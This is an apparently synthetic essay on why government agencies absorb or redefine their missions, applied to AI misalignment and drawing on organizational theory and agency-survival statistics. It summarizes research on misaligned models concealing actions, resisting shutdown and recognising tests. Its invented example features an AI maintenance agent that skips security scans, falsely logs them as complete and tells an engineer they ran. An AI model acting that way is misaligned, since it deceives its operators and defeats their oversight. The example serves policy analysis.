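# When government agencies redefine their missions, and whether AI misalignment could make them do so

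## What it means for an agency to redefine its mission

A legislature or chief executive sets up a government agency to do part of the public's work, such as inspecting food, collecting taxes or catching spies. The agency's purpose usually comes from a statute, which its staff turn into daily routines. Eventually a problem arises that nobody foresaw when the statute passed. Lawmakers can create a new agency for it or, as the legal scholar Lee (2019) describes, delegate it to an existing one. Officials there may treat the problem as more of their usual work, but sometimes they change their view of what the agency is for.

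Scholars of public administration have long asked why some agencies redefine their missions and others do not. The question has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems sometimes behave in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended, and most of the agencies that might deal with this developed around other problems. Whether one of them could come to treat such behavior as its responsibility depends on what it takes for an agency to redefine its mission.

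### Mission, core task and absorption

An agency's mission is the purpose that the law gives it and that its people treat in practice as their own. The definition needs both parts because a statute can list a purpose that nobody at the agency works on, and officials can spend years on something the statute barely mentions. Official goals are also often too broad to determine what employees do day to day. The blogger davekasten gives the example "Promote the long-range security and well-being of the United States" in a review of the political scientist James Q. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency instead builds its own culture around its critical tasks.

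The core task is the work by which an agency's staff mainly judge themselves and each other. It might be solving cases for detectives and recovering money for tax inspectors. It also affects what officials notice. Lee examines the idea that an agency should have a core mission and put it first, and warns that officials who rank their duties this way will pay selective attention to their other duties. The public administration scholar Kettl (2012) goes further in *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, an essay on Wilson's legacy, arguing that a narrow enough culture can undermine the mission it developed to serve.

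Absorption means handling a new problem with existing tasks, categories and staff, so that the mission stays the same. It differs from neglect because officials may work late and open hundreds of files on the problem, but they only handle it in a form they already recognize.

An agency redefines its mission when its purpose changes lastingly, and the change shows in its budget, staffing, promotions and decisions as well as its statements. A crash program that ends when news coverage fades doesn't count. In practice, redefinition can be hard to distinguish from absorption, since an agency that takes in enough unfamiliar cases may gradually acquire a new purpose without anyone announcing it.

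### Five markers of redefinition

An outsider needs some way to tell whether a mission has changed. Five observable signs help:

- Written purpose: the statute, mission statement or strategic plan names the new problem as something the agency exists to deal with.
- Money and staff: budget and posts move to the problem, and come out of older work if the total does not grow.
- Hiring and promotion: the agency recruits people who know the problem, and some of them rise to posts with authority over everyone else.
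- What counts as a case or a success: officials can open a file on the problem in its own terms, and they get credit for handling it well.
- Decisions: the agency blocks, funds or investigates something that officials following the old mission would have let pass.

Written purpose is the easiest of these to change, and a new mission statement alone proves little. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (2016), Boin, Kofman and colleagues tracked the stated purposes of 142 independent US federal agencies between 1933 and 2011, using entries in the government's official manual. They counted 1,029 minor changes, in which an agency added or dropped one purpose, and 153 major ones involving two or more. Forty-two agencies never changed their stated mission, while thirteen changed it at least 20 times. Over 78 years, 20 changes is about one every four years, and it is hard to believe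 that any agency became a different organization that often. The agencies also supply the manual's text themselves, and Boin and colleagues acknowledge that a mission statement may mask what an organization really does.

An agency's stated priorities or vocabulary can change without a comparable change in its work. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) made national security, including counterterrorism, its top priority in 1998, yet only about six percent of its personnel worked on counterterrorism on September 11, 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Law Enforcement, Counterterrorism, and Intelligence Collection in the United States*. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". An agency can follow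 such an order in every document it issues without changing anyone's job.

The remaining markers can also mislead, though they are harder to fake. A director can fund a new office but give it no authority, or hire specialists and keep them away from decisions. The most telling sign inside an agency is probably how it defines success. In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Biber (2009) argues that agencies with several goals systematically underperform on those that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. A new problem usually has no accepted measure at first. If an agency funds work on the problem but still judges staff by the old measures, they have a strong reason to return to the work that earns them credit.

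An agency's decisions are the strongest evidence that it has redefined its mission, but they take the longest to appear. Interpreting them also requires judging what officials would have done under the old mission, which is easy to get wrong after the fact. The case for calling something a redefinition is therefore stronger when several markers change together, and stronger still if the changes last after the people who made them have left.

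### Misalignment, misuse and accidents

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, without anyone directing it to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it somewhat more broadly, to include conflicts with human values and norms as well as intentions, and describes two ways it can arise. First, developers may train a system toward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good training data. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

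Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes it from misalignment by who, if anyone, has bad intent. When a hacker uses an AI system to help attack a power company, the hacker has the bad intent. In the paper's example of misalignment, a system gives confident answers that pass human checking even though the system "knows" they are wrong. The paper uses "know" very loosely, to include cases where training has left a model with something like an instinctive bias.

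Shah and colleagues use the term "mistakes" for ordinary accidents, which involve no bad intent by any person or AI. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. They treat structural risks as a separate category, in which harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations or systems and no single one is at fault.

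The distinction between misuse, accidents and misalignment matters to agencies because governments already have some people who deal with culprits and others who deal with accidents. Misuse has a culprit, and an accident has a cause that investigators can usually trace. A misaligned system offers no culprit and, unlike the cause of an ordinary accident, may act to avoid discovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists concealing undesirable actions and resisting shutdown among the behaviors that misalignment could lead to. It also classifies loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system, as a malfunction. That classification is reasonable in a survey of risks, but in a government it would send the problem to the people who handle accidents.

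The categories overlap. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Misalignment also differs from loss of control, though much of the literature treats them together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could by itself cause people to lose control, without any AI system gaining it.

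Reducing one risk can even increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment techniques that avoid this are possible in principle. A system that faithfully does what people want can also do what people with harmful aims want. An agency that keeps a single tally of "AI risk" would miss this tradeoff, and its officials could not infer anything about misalignment from good figures on misuse.

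### An invented example

In an invented case, an insurance company leases an AI agent to maintain its claims software. The agent has to finish its updates overnight and run a security scan after each one. The scans are slow, and in the third week the agent begins to skip them and log them as completed. Nobody told it to do this, and no outsider broke in. When an engineer asks whether the scans are running, the agent says they are. She learns that they aren't two months later, when the scanning service's bill is far too low. The insurer reports the matter to three agencies.

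The cyber agency's intake form has a field for the security flaw, which in this case is that the agent's account had permission to edit its own logs. Officials rate the severity, publish an advisory and recommend that customers remove the permission. This is good advice, but the form has no field for the model's conduct, and another company that uses the same model with different permissions could read the advisory and conclude that it has nothing to worry about.

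At the consumer agency, lawyers look for a seller who misled a buyer. They find a brochure that promised a complete audit trail and classify the case as a deceptive product. The seller corrects the brochure and pays a refund. But the seller had believed the brochure, and the model wrote the false log entries. The seller could settle the complaint by stating in a new brochure that the logs may be unreliable, while the unchanged model continues to maintain software for other customers.

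The standards body comes closest. Its staff see that no accepted test covers falsified logs, so they record a testing gap and write a test to fill it. This response has a less obvious weakness, because it assumes that the right test would have caught the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models could distinguish a test from real use. A model that can do so might pass the new test and keep skipping scans at the insurer, but the staff would close the file once they published the test.

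All three filings are accurate. An official who read them would know about a permission, a brochure and a missing test, but not why the model hid what it had done, whether it does the same for other customers, whether its developer can correct it, or who should decide whether it may keep running. If one of the agencies had redefined its mission around misalignment, its staff would have opened a file on the model's conduct and kept it open until the developer corrected that conduct or withdrew the model. Among the listed markers, the change would appear first in what the agency counts as a case, and then in a decision to restrict the model even if the permission, the brochure and the test were all in order.

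### Five conditions that might bring redefinition about

Five conditions might move an agency from absorption to redefinition. A focusing event, meaning a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time, can make the old way of classifying a problem look indefensible. A new agency starts without an established core task to protect. A determined leader can reorder priorities and choose whom to promote. Professionals hired from outside bring their own standards of good work, which may differ from those of existing staff. A mandate, meaning a duty set by statute, can oblige officials to act on something they would otherwise give low priority. Each condition is plausible, but each could also fail. For instance, a new agency may inherit its staff and habits from an old one, and a leader may leave within two years.

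### The case for absorption

Redefinition is not always better than absorption. Absorption is fast because the staff, budget and legal powers already exist. It is also lawful, whereas improvised redefinition may not be, because an agency has only the authority that legislators gave it. A consumer agency that began to rule on the aims of AI models under a statute about deceptive sales would risk a lawsuit, and it might deserve to lose.

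A cyber agency's existing skills are more useful against misalignment than the invented example may suggest. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defense. The first is to train the model well. The second, borrowed from computer security, assumes that training has failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access, logging its actions and watching for anomalies. The agency's staff already know how to do these things. In the example, removing the agent's permission to edit its logs would have made the insurer safer even if nobody ever understood why the model had used that permission.

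For misuse and accidents, absorbing the new risks into an agency's existing mission may often be enough. Shah and colleagues judge that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk from AI mistakes, and that law, police and intelligence services are fairly effective at preventing deliberate, severe harm. They add that highly capable AI could disrupt those institutions by giving more people expertise and making offenders harder to detect.

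Redefining a mission also has drawbacks. Boin and colleagues summarize a school of organizational research that expects fundamental change to provoke resistance, rest on poor information and come too late to help. It also holds that organizations owe much of their legitimacy to being reliable and accountable. It is hard for a legislature to hold an agency accountable if the agency's purpose changes with each alarm. Giving the new problem to a separate, specialized body is not always better. After the Gulf oil spill and the US housing collapse, policymakers reorganized the responsible agencies to give each a clearer focus. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine that reasoning. In the model, uncertainty about which goal comes first hurts performance, but one agency with competing missions can still outperform two separate ones when the underlying tasks need coordination.

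Absorption works best when the new problem resembles the old ones and officials can safely learn from early cases. For many risks, Shah and colleagues accept releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong, and then fixing it. They reject this approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, where waiting for the first case is unacceptable. How much misalignment belongs in that class is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found too little evidence to determine whether the tendencies of today's systems would grow into a risk of losing control. If misaligned behavior stays small and easy to patch, the cyber agency's advisory was roughly the right response, and rebuilding an agency around the problem would be an expensive mistake.

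## What theories of organizations say can change a mission

Sociologists and political scientists have argued since at least the 1950s about what makes organizations change, and all five conditions come up in their debate. Six theories are especially relevant. Some give reasons to expect that a condition will change an agency's mission, while others suggest that it will fail to do so or even protect the old mission.

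### Leaders who set an agency's purpose

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave leaders a central role in his 1957 account of institutions. *Institutional Crisis and the Policy Agenda* (Ansell, Boin and Kuipers, 2016) builds on his account. It describes a strong institution as one whose staff share a few core values and a way of working that expresses them, and whose mission outsiders respect. When the world outside changes, leaders have to adjust enough to keep the trust of politicians and the public without giving up the core values. Selznick considered this the most important and most difficult task of leadership.

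A leader who does it well may therefore prevent a redefinition. Ansell and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Bureau of Prisons, whose early leaders, Sanford Bates and James Bennett, developed a philosophy of running prisons. The bureau kept to it while growing from a handful of prisons in the 1930s to more than 100, even as budgets shrank, presidents changed, and views about prison labor shifted. By the five markers, this was absorption, and it apparently succeeded.

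Wilson's emphasis on critical tasks suggests that to change a mission, a leader would have to change the work staff do and make doing it well a way to earn promotion and the respect of colleagues. A new mission statement would have little effect until then. Boin and colleagues cite Wilson and Selznick for the assumptions that mission statements do not change easily and that a change in them reflects a shift in how leaders see the organization's goals.

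Selznick's theory would be hard to defend if agencies often took up lasting new core tasks under leaders who had shown no interest in those tasks. A new mission that disappeared when its leader left would be weaker evidence against the theory, because Selznick could reply that the leader had never built the new values into the organization.

### Structural inertia and replacement

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman were much more doubtful that leaders could change organizations. In papers from 1977 and 1984, they argued that most of the variety among organizations comes from people founding new ones, which then replace the old. Existing organizations do change, sometimes radically, but rarely in time to help themselves. They called this structural inertia, meaning that organizations' core features change more slowly than their surroundings.

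The warnings about resistance, poor information, bad timing and lost reliability in the case for absorption come from this research. According to Boin and colleagues, resistance makes a reform so difficult in the short run that leaders often give up. Reform gets harder as it moves from peripheral matters toward the organization's core, yet new conditions usually require core changes. Meanwhile, a new organization that suits those conditions wins the competition for resources.

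Later work put parts of this argument into formal logic. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) derived two results about an organization's hazard of mortality, meaning its risk of dying at a given moment if it has survived until then. A change in an organization's structure raises the hazard more if the change has greater structural and cultural significance, and the hazard keeps rising for as long as the reorganization lasts. In *The evolution of inertia* (2004), they proved that if no organizations enter a population from outside, its typical member becomes more inert as time passes, because selection favors inert organizations. These results are theorems, so how well they describe real organizations depends on how well their assumptions do.

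The assumptions fit companies better than government, because a company that no longer suits its market runs out of money, while an agency that no longer suits its problem may keep its budget for decades. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), points out that an agency can last forever if no new legislation passes. Even so, about half of the 142 agencies that Boin and colleagues tracked had ceased to exist by the end of 2011. But legislatures and presidents closed or merged them, possibly for reasons unrelated to how well the agencies suited their problems.

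Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that a new agency has the best hope of handling an unfamiliar problem, and that deeply reorganizing an old one is dangerous. One successful reform would not refute the theory, because it is meant to explain whole populations of organizations. Evidence that many old agencies changed their core tasks promptly, and then lasted as long as those that did not, would count strongly against it.

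### Agencies that their opponents help to design

In a 1989 essay on the politics of bureaucratic structure, the political scientist Terry Moe gave reasons to doubt that creating a new agency would help when old ones cannot change. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the essay, quotes its main point: "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

The argument starts with an interest group that has won enough support for an agency it wants but knows its opponents may hold power in a few years. To protect the agency, the group asks for detailed rules, few political appointees and court-like procedures, even though these make the agency clumsier. It also favors professionals, who behave predictably and tend to resist political interference. But the group usually needs some of its opponents' votes, and the opponents want the agency to fail. They obtain rights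 to appeal and delay its decisions, and ways for politicians to intervene. Presidents, who want control, then add their own layer of structure. In Moe's account, both sides burdened the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, from the start. Labor imposed awkward procedures to force it to act, and business split up its authority.

According to Wikisum, Moe held that these early choices normally matter more and last longer than later ones. The 2005 article helps explain why. American lawmaking has many points where someone can block a bill, so it takes a strong coalition to create an agency but only a weak one to protect it from formal change.

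This complicates three of the five conditions. A new agency starts with a structure that its enemies helped to choose. A mandate that supporters wrote in great detail to constrain future opponents may also constrain officials who face a problem nobody foresaw. Professionals who are good at resisting interference could also resist a new mission.

An agency's creators do not always have to compromise with opponents. Howell and Lewis (2002) point out that presidents who cannot persuade Congress to build an agency often create one themselves. A president acting alone can presumably choose a design with fewer concessions to opponents. But the agency is probably less durable, since a later president may be able to undo it without a new law.

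One could test Moe's theory by comparing agencies that faced strong opposition at their founding with agencies that faced little. If both groups began with equally workable structures, the theory would be wrong about what makes agencies ineffective. If later legislatures redesigned agencies often and thoroughly, that would count against its claim about how long the first design lasts.

### Old departments with new purposes

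*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) describes old departments that acquired new purposes, often against the wishes of powerful politicians. It compares the US Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the Department of the Interior between 1860 and 1930. All three had existed for at least a generation by 1900.

Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Department of Agriculture, wanted control of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Department of the Interior. The Speaker of the House opposed him. Pinchot publicized his bureau's expertise and built a coalition that included both the Sierra Club and western ranchers' organizations, and in 1905 Congress transferred the reserves. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the act had not provided for. A year later Harvey Wiley, who ran the same department's Chemistry Bureau, won a national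 food and drug law after a twenty-year campaign, with the support of more than 100 organizations.

Carpenter attributes such successes to reputation. Officials start with a small experimental program. If it works, they become known for doing something no other body can. They build ties to many kinds of supporters, so their standing does not depend on one party, class or industry. Politicians then defer to them even when preferring a different policy, and may let them help write the law. The mandate comes late in this sequence, after officials have done the new work for years.

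The Interior Department shows that legal power and money were not enough. It managed vast public lands and, from 1902, had more than $100 million to spend on developing dry land in the West, yet Carpenter calls it perhaps the most politically feeble agency of its time. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, did no better, although it was newer and freer of party patronage. In 1913 Congress told it to value the railroads' assets and doubled its size. Politicians expected the work to take a decade, but even the crudest estimates were not ready until 1933. In 1920 Congress also told the commission to plan the consolidation of the railroads, but every year from 1926 to 1928 the commission asked to be relieved of the job.

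Carpenter argues that agencies developed their own aims separately, often because officials hired through their own networks. He disputes the common view that recruiting and promoting officials on merit was enough to produce those aims. This suggests that professional credentials matter less than whether an agency recruits people for a particular purpose.

A weakness of the theory is that reputation is hard to measure separately from the deference it is supposed to explain. Researchers may infer that an agency had a good reputation just because it got its way. The theory would be testable if they measured reputation in advance. It would fail if agencies with strong reputations and diverse allies were no more likely to take on new purposes than agencies without them.

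### Policy windows

Officials may wait a long time for politicians to be receptive. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for the timing. In his theory, people draw attention to problems, specialists develop proposals and politicians respond to political pressures, and these activities usually go on separately. A crisis can briefly open a policy window. Policy changes if a policy entrepreneur, meaning somebody willing to put effort into promoting a proposal, can connect that proposal to the problem while the politics are favorable and before the window closes.

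Carpenter's history of postal savings banks fits this pattern. Congress balked at the idea in the early 1890s, when the Post Office was running a large deficit. Officials reduced the deficit and won allies among farmers and reformers. The financial panic of 1907 then gave them a chance to promote the old proposal, and Congress passed the Postal Savings Act in 1910. Besides the panic, it helped that officials already had a plan and that the department looked able to carry it out.

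In Kingdon's theory, then, a focusing event can change a mission when a solution is ready and politicians are receptive. If a case like the insurer's falsified scan logs became a national scandal, the result would depend partly on whether somebody already had a workable plan for investigating a model's conduct. Without one, officials would probably use a familiar measure, such as the cyber agency's advisory.

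It would count against the theory if an agency lastingly redefined its mission after a shock for which nobody had prepared a proposal. To test this, researchers would have to list the available proposals before the shock, because so many ideas circulate in a capital city that a historian can nearly always find one that resembles what was done. The theory is also better at explaining why policies are adopted than what happens afterward. The railroad commission's record shows that officials can receive a new duty and fail to adopt it as their own.

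### Institutional crisis

In Kingdon's theory a crisis draws attention to a problem in the world. Sometimes the agency becomes the problem. Ansell and colleagues call this an institutional crisis, in which critics dispute both the policy and the organizations and rules that carry it out. They describe a process that usually begins long before the public notices:

1. An agency delivers less than it promises. People accept this within limits, since nobody expects the police to catch every criminal.
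2. The shortfall becomes harder to accept, because the agency changes while expectations stay the same or expectations change while the agency does not.
3. Media coverage turns hostile, and the argument moves from specialists to politicians.
4. A focusing event comes to symbolize everything that critics dislike about the agency.
5. The agency loses legitimacy, and calls for reform extend to its basic structure.

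Performance can matter less than how people perceive it. A series of dramatic escapes set off an institutional crisis in the Dutch prison system in the early 1990s, even though the escape rate had been falling for years. It fell from 4 per 1,000 inmates in 1984 to 2 per 1,000 in 1990 and 1 per 1,000 in 1992.

Ansell and colleagues criticize what they call the crisis-reform thesis, the assumption that reform simply follows crisis. They argue that the outcome depends on how strong the institution was before the crisis and how capable its leaders are. A strong institution with capable leaders accepts some of its critics' demands and keeps its core. If its leaders cannot adapt, it resists until opponents take control and replace its agenda. Capable leaders of a weak institution can assemble a new purpose from the pieces they have. Without such leaders, a weak institution goes through repeated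 reforms that change little, a pattern Ansell and colleagues see in American education policy.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is their example of a weak institution with a capable leader. It began as a loose collection of civil defense and disaster programs, and a 1992 congressional report described it as a dumping ground for political appointees. After it handled several hurricanes badly, President Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, its first director with experience in emergency management. Witt stopped the patronage and united the programs around preparing for all hazards, with less emphasis on civil defense. This apparent redefinition did not last. After the September 11 attacks, the government moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, where it lost much of its budget and independence. It had lost most of its standing when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005,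 and its slow response set off an institutional crisis.

A crisis of legitimacy can also reduce an agency's work without giving it a new mission. In 2014 the Dutch Healthcare Authority, a regulator, lost public trust after a civil servant's 600-page report on its internal failings became public. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *When institutions storm the agenda* reports that a committee found conflicts among the authority's tasks and recommended giving some of them to other bodies, and the minister agreed.

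The theory allows so many outcomes that it could fit almost any case after the fact. Testing it requires judging, before a crisis, how strong the institution is and how capable its leaders are. The theory would fail if outcomes bore no relation to those judgments. Institutional crises that repeatedly struck agencies with no earlier loss of support would also count against it.

### Where the theories conflict

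Theorists disagree most sharply about whether an existing agency can change at all. Hannan and Freeman thought that organizations rarely change in time, while Carpenter shows two old departments doing things their founders would not have recognized. Much of this disagreement may be about speed. Wiley needed twenty years to get his law, which an organizational ecologist could still call too slow for most problems. Inertia theory is harder to reconcile with the case of the railroad commission, which was newer than the Post Office but adapted worse.

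The theories also disagree about whether pressure must come from outside. In Moe's account, interest groups and politicians shape agencies from outside, whereas in Carpenter's, agency officials create much of the outside pressure themselves. Ansell and colleagues take a middle position, in which an event acts as a catalyst on weaknesses that developed inside the organization. Boin and colleagues note that leaders who act before a crisis may have more freedom over how to carry out a change, but have to work harder to convince employees that it is necessary. Carpenter's cases show that officials can start a change without a shock, although the postal savings case suggests they may need one to complete it.

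Kingdon's theory says that for a shock to work, somebody must have a prepared proposal to promote while the window is open. Witt seems to have needed less, because he rearranged programs FEMA already had, but he could not have done so if the programs and the expertise had not existed. An agency with neither a plan nor the programs and expertise to make one will probably respond to a shock with the kind of endless reform that Ansell and colleagues describe in weak institutions.

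The theories also conflict over mandates. Moe argues that the founding statute shapes an agency for decades, while Carpenter concludes that "legislation cannot hard-wire administrative outcomes". Both can be right, because a law can more easily stop an agency from doing something than make it competent.

These theories make predictions, but they are not enough to rank the five conditions. FEMA's recovery in the 1990s followed a public failure and involved a new director with outside expertise and a president's support, so several theories could explain it. Separating the effects of the conditions requires evidence from agencies that had some of them but not others. The table lists the predictions to compare with that evidence.

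| Theory | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership (Selznick, Wilson) | A leader who changes daily work and what earns respect | New missions last only if staff adopt the new task as their own; capable leaders often preserve the old one |
| Structural inertia (Hannan and Freeman) | A new agency | New bodies take on new problems; old ones change too late or put their survival at risk |
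| Structural politics (Moe) | The founding statute and the coalition behind it | New agencies begin with handicaps from their opponents and keep them |
| Reputation (Carpenter) | Proven ability and diverse allies | Old agencies can take on new purposes, and the mandate follows the work |
| Policy windows (Kingdon) | A focusing event, a ready proposal and receptive politicians together | Shocks without a ready proposal bring attention but little lasting change |
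| Institutional crisis (Ansell and colleagues) | Lost legitimacy, with leaders able to respond | Results range from renewal to endless reform, depending on the institution's strength and its leaders |

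## Statistical studies of many agencies and officials

Comparing many agencies or officials is one way to separate the effects of the five conditions. But mission redefinition is hard to count, so researchers have mostly measured related outcomes, such as how long an agency survived, what Congress discussed after a disaster, or whether a local official adopted a new practice.

### Changing a mission and staying alive

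Boin and colleagues used their record of stated purposes to test whether agencies that adapt last longer. Scholars of public administration usually assume that they do, while the theory of structural inertia predicts the opposite. The government's manual had listed each of the 142 agencies as independent for at least one year. Two researchers compared each year's list of purposes with the previous year's and counted how many were added and removed. In a check on 20 agencies, they agreed on about 95 percent of 12,800 coded items. They also recorded the laws that affected each agency and the date it ended by being abolished, divided, merged or absorbed into another office.

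The paper's averages for mission change need correcting. It gives one minor change every 5 years and one major change every 20 years for each agency, but 153 major changes over the 4,885 agency-years (one agency observed for one year) in the survival analysis would be one every 32 years. The total of 1,182 separate changes is also hard to reconcile with the paper's summary statistics, in which 92.7 percent of agency-years had no change, leaving about 357 that did.

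The figure of 1,029 "minor changes" is probably the total number of purposes that agencies added or dropped. The average numbers of additions and removals per year imply a total of about 1,020. If so, an agency revised its stated mission about once every 14 years, which is more believable than the original figures and closer to what inertia theory predicts.

To estimate how mission changes affected survival, Boin and colleagues used a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long things last. It represents an agency's risk of ending at age *t* as

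λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × exp(β*x*)

where λ₀(*t*) is a baseline risk that can vary with age, *x* is a characteristic of the agency, and β measures how much that characteristic matters. With several characteristics, the model adds up their β*x* terms. When *x* increases by one, the risk is multiplied by exp(β), which is called the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 2 means double the risk in a given year, and a ratio of 0.5 means half. In this sample, about 1.5 percent of agencies ended in an average year.

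Mission change in itself had no statistically significant effect on survival. The hazard ratio for adding a purpose was 0.43, but the standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.1 to 1.9, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or almost twice the risk. Boin and colleagues found no clear benefit from leaving the mission alone either, so the result doesn't support inertia theory.

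The timing of a change did seem to matter. The table shows estimates for mission changes before, during and after a legislative intervention (a law that affected the agency). The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals based on the published standard errors, and the last column applies each ratio to a base risk of 1.5 percent a year.

| When the mission changed | Hazard ratio | Approximate range | Yearly risk of ending |
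|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the intervention | 4.06 | 1.6 to 10 | 6% |
| One year before | 7.43 | 3.2 to 17 | 11% |
| Same year | 8.75 | 2.7 to 29 | 13% |
| One year after | 0.23 | 0.04 to 1.5 | 0.3% |
| Two years after | 0.12 | 0.01 to 1.0 | 0.2% |

The one-year and two-year estimates come from separate models. The table shows the same-year estimate from the two-year model, and the one-year model gives a much lower same-year ratio of 3.58.

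Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency does best to wait for legislators to act and then adapt its mission. They suggest that changing early attracts political attention and may make the agency look as if it has problems. Reorganizing is also costly, so a sensible agency might do it only when it has to.

### Problems with the timing result

The striking ratios rest on very few cases. Only about 49 of the 4,885 agency-years count as a mission change one year before an intervention, and the published correlations imply that about five agencies ended in those years. About 59 agency-years count as a change two years after an intervention, with about one ending, roughly what one would expect at the base rate of 1.5 percent. The apparent protection therefore comes from the model's adjustments for other factors, and one more closure could have changed it considerably.

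The label "proactive" also depends on hindsight. A mission revision made in 1970 counts as proactive if Congress passes a law about the agency in 1971, which officials cannot know in advance, and otherwise counts as neither proactive nor reactive. The estimate therefore describes agencies that changed shortly before Congress intervened, whether or not they anticipated a new problem. An agency already in political trouble might rewrite its mission in the hope of surviving and be closed anyway, in which case the trouble would explain both the new mission and the closure. Boin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure political support.

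A more basic worry is that the paper's definitions do not rule out counting the law that ended an agency as the intervention. In the paper's correlations, agency-years labeled proactive were no more likely than others to include a change in the mission statement, so the label apparently marks some other year, possibly the year of the intervention. If so, the result could partly reflect counting the same law as both the intervention and the end of the agency.

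Agencies may also face low risk after reactive change for a reason other than their new mission statements. If Congress has amended an agency's statute and the agency still exists two years later, legislators have recently considered its future and decided to keep it.

The result also doesn't refute Carpenter's account of officials who took on new work before they had a mandate. Pinchot and Wiley ran bureaus inside a cabinet department, and Boin and colleagues excluded such bureaus because the manual has too little consistent information on them. Mission statements also can't show whether officials had been doing the new work for years before anyone wrote it down.

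The study tests what happens to agencies after their missions change. It was not designed to show what causes those changes, so it provides little evidence about whether focusing events, leaders or outside professionals can cause them. At most, it gives the leaders of independent agencies a reason to be careful about announcing a new purpose before legislators approve it.

### How an agency's original design affects its survival

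A new agency can only develop a lasting mission if it survives. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, studied 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 (59 percent) had ended, and the median agency had lasted ten years. Many people nonetheless believe that agencies live forever. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* mentions the departments of education and energy, which still existed despite many Republican vows to abolish them.

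Estimates of how often agencies end depend heavily on what counts as an ending. In *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, an earlier analysis of the same 142 independent agencies, Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues contrast Lewis's result with Herbert Kaufman's 1976 finding that only about 15 percent of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name and functions both changed. By that rule, the National Archives would have ended in 1949, when it became the National Archives and Records Service, even though it kept the same leader, building and staff.

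An agency that takes on a new purpose and a new name could appear in Lewis's data as one agency ending and another beginning. Lewis was mainly interested in whether an agency's original design lasted, and gave the example of four narcotics agencies that ended when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, which supporters of stricter drug enforcement preferred to the old agencies. Some of the 250 endings may therefore be mission redefinitions, while in others a successor with a new name may have carried on much the same work.

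Lewis tested five features that protect an agency from the president:

- Congress created it by statute, as it did 42 percent of the agencies.
- The president could not restructure it using the special reorganization powers that Congress granted for much of the period from 1945 to 1984.
- It did not go through the normal White House budget review. This applied to 39 agencies.
- Its leaders served fixed terms.
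- The law limited how many of its leaders could belong to one party.

Agencies with such protections lasted significantly longer. Kuipers and colleagues found that 185 of the 291 non-independent agencies in Lewis's dataset had ended (64 percent), compared with 53 of the 148 independent ones (36 percent). These percentages do not account for the agencies' ages or other differences between them.

Lewis thinks protected agencies last longer only partly because they are harder to abolish. In Lewis's account, an agency shielded from the president also makes policies closer to what the middle member of Congress wants. Congressional preferences change more slowly than those of successive presidents, so legislators have less reason to close the agency. Lewis assumes this link because nobody has a measure of policy that works across all agencies, but the theory can be tested indirectly. Fixed terms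 and party limits hardly affect how difficult an agency is to abolish, so if they prolong its life, the reason is more likely to be its policies.

If Lewis is right, a design that helps an agency survive may also make its mission harder to change. The agency lasts because its policies stay acceptable to a Congress that changes slowly. This durability is useful if the agency's founders gave it the right purpose, but less so if that purpose later needs to change and Congress has not yet noticed.

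Boin and colleagues controlled for several aspects of agency design. They placed agencies on a four-level scale according to the authority that created them, with an act of Congress at the top, followed by a reorganization plan, an executive order, and an order by a department or the military. Each step down the scale multiplied the risk of ending by 1.56, which implies that an agency created by executive order had about 2.4 times the risk of one created by statute. Agencies with budgets in the smallest quarter had 3.15 times the risk of larger ones. If these effects multiply, as the model assumes, a small agency created by executive order would have nearly eight times the risk of a larger one created by statute. A sunset clause, which sets a condition or date for an agency to close, had a hazard ratio of 2.67. The hazard ratio for agencies run by a board was 0.67, but it was not statistically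 significant.

These figures suggest that creating a new agency is a less promising way to get a new mission, particularly if a president creates a small one without Congress, but they are only associations. Presidents may use executive orders for work they expect to be temporary, and wartime bodies often close because their job is done. Boin and colleagues got similar results after removing agencies with sunset clauses, but an agency can have a temporary purpose without a formal end date.

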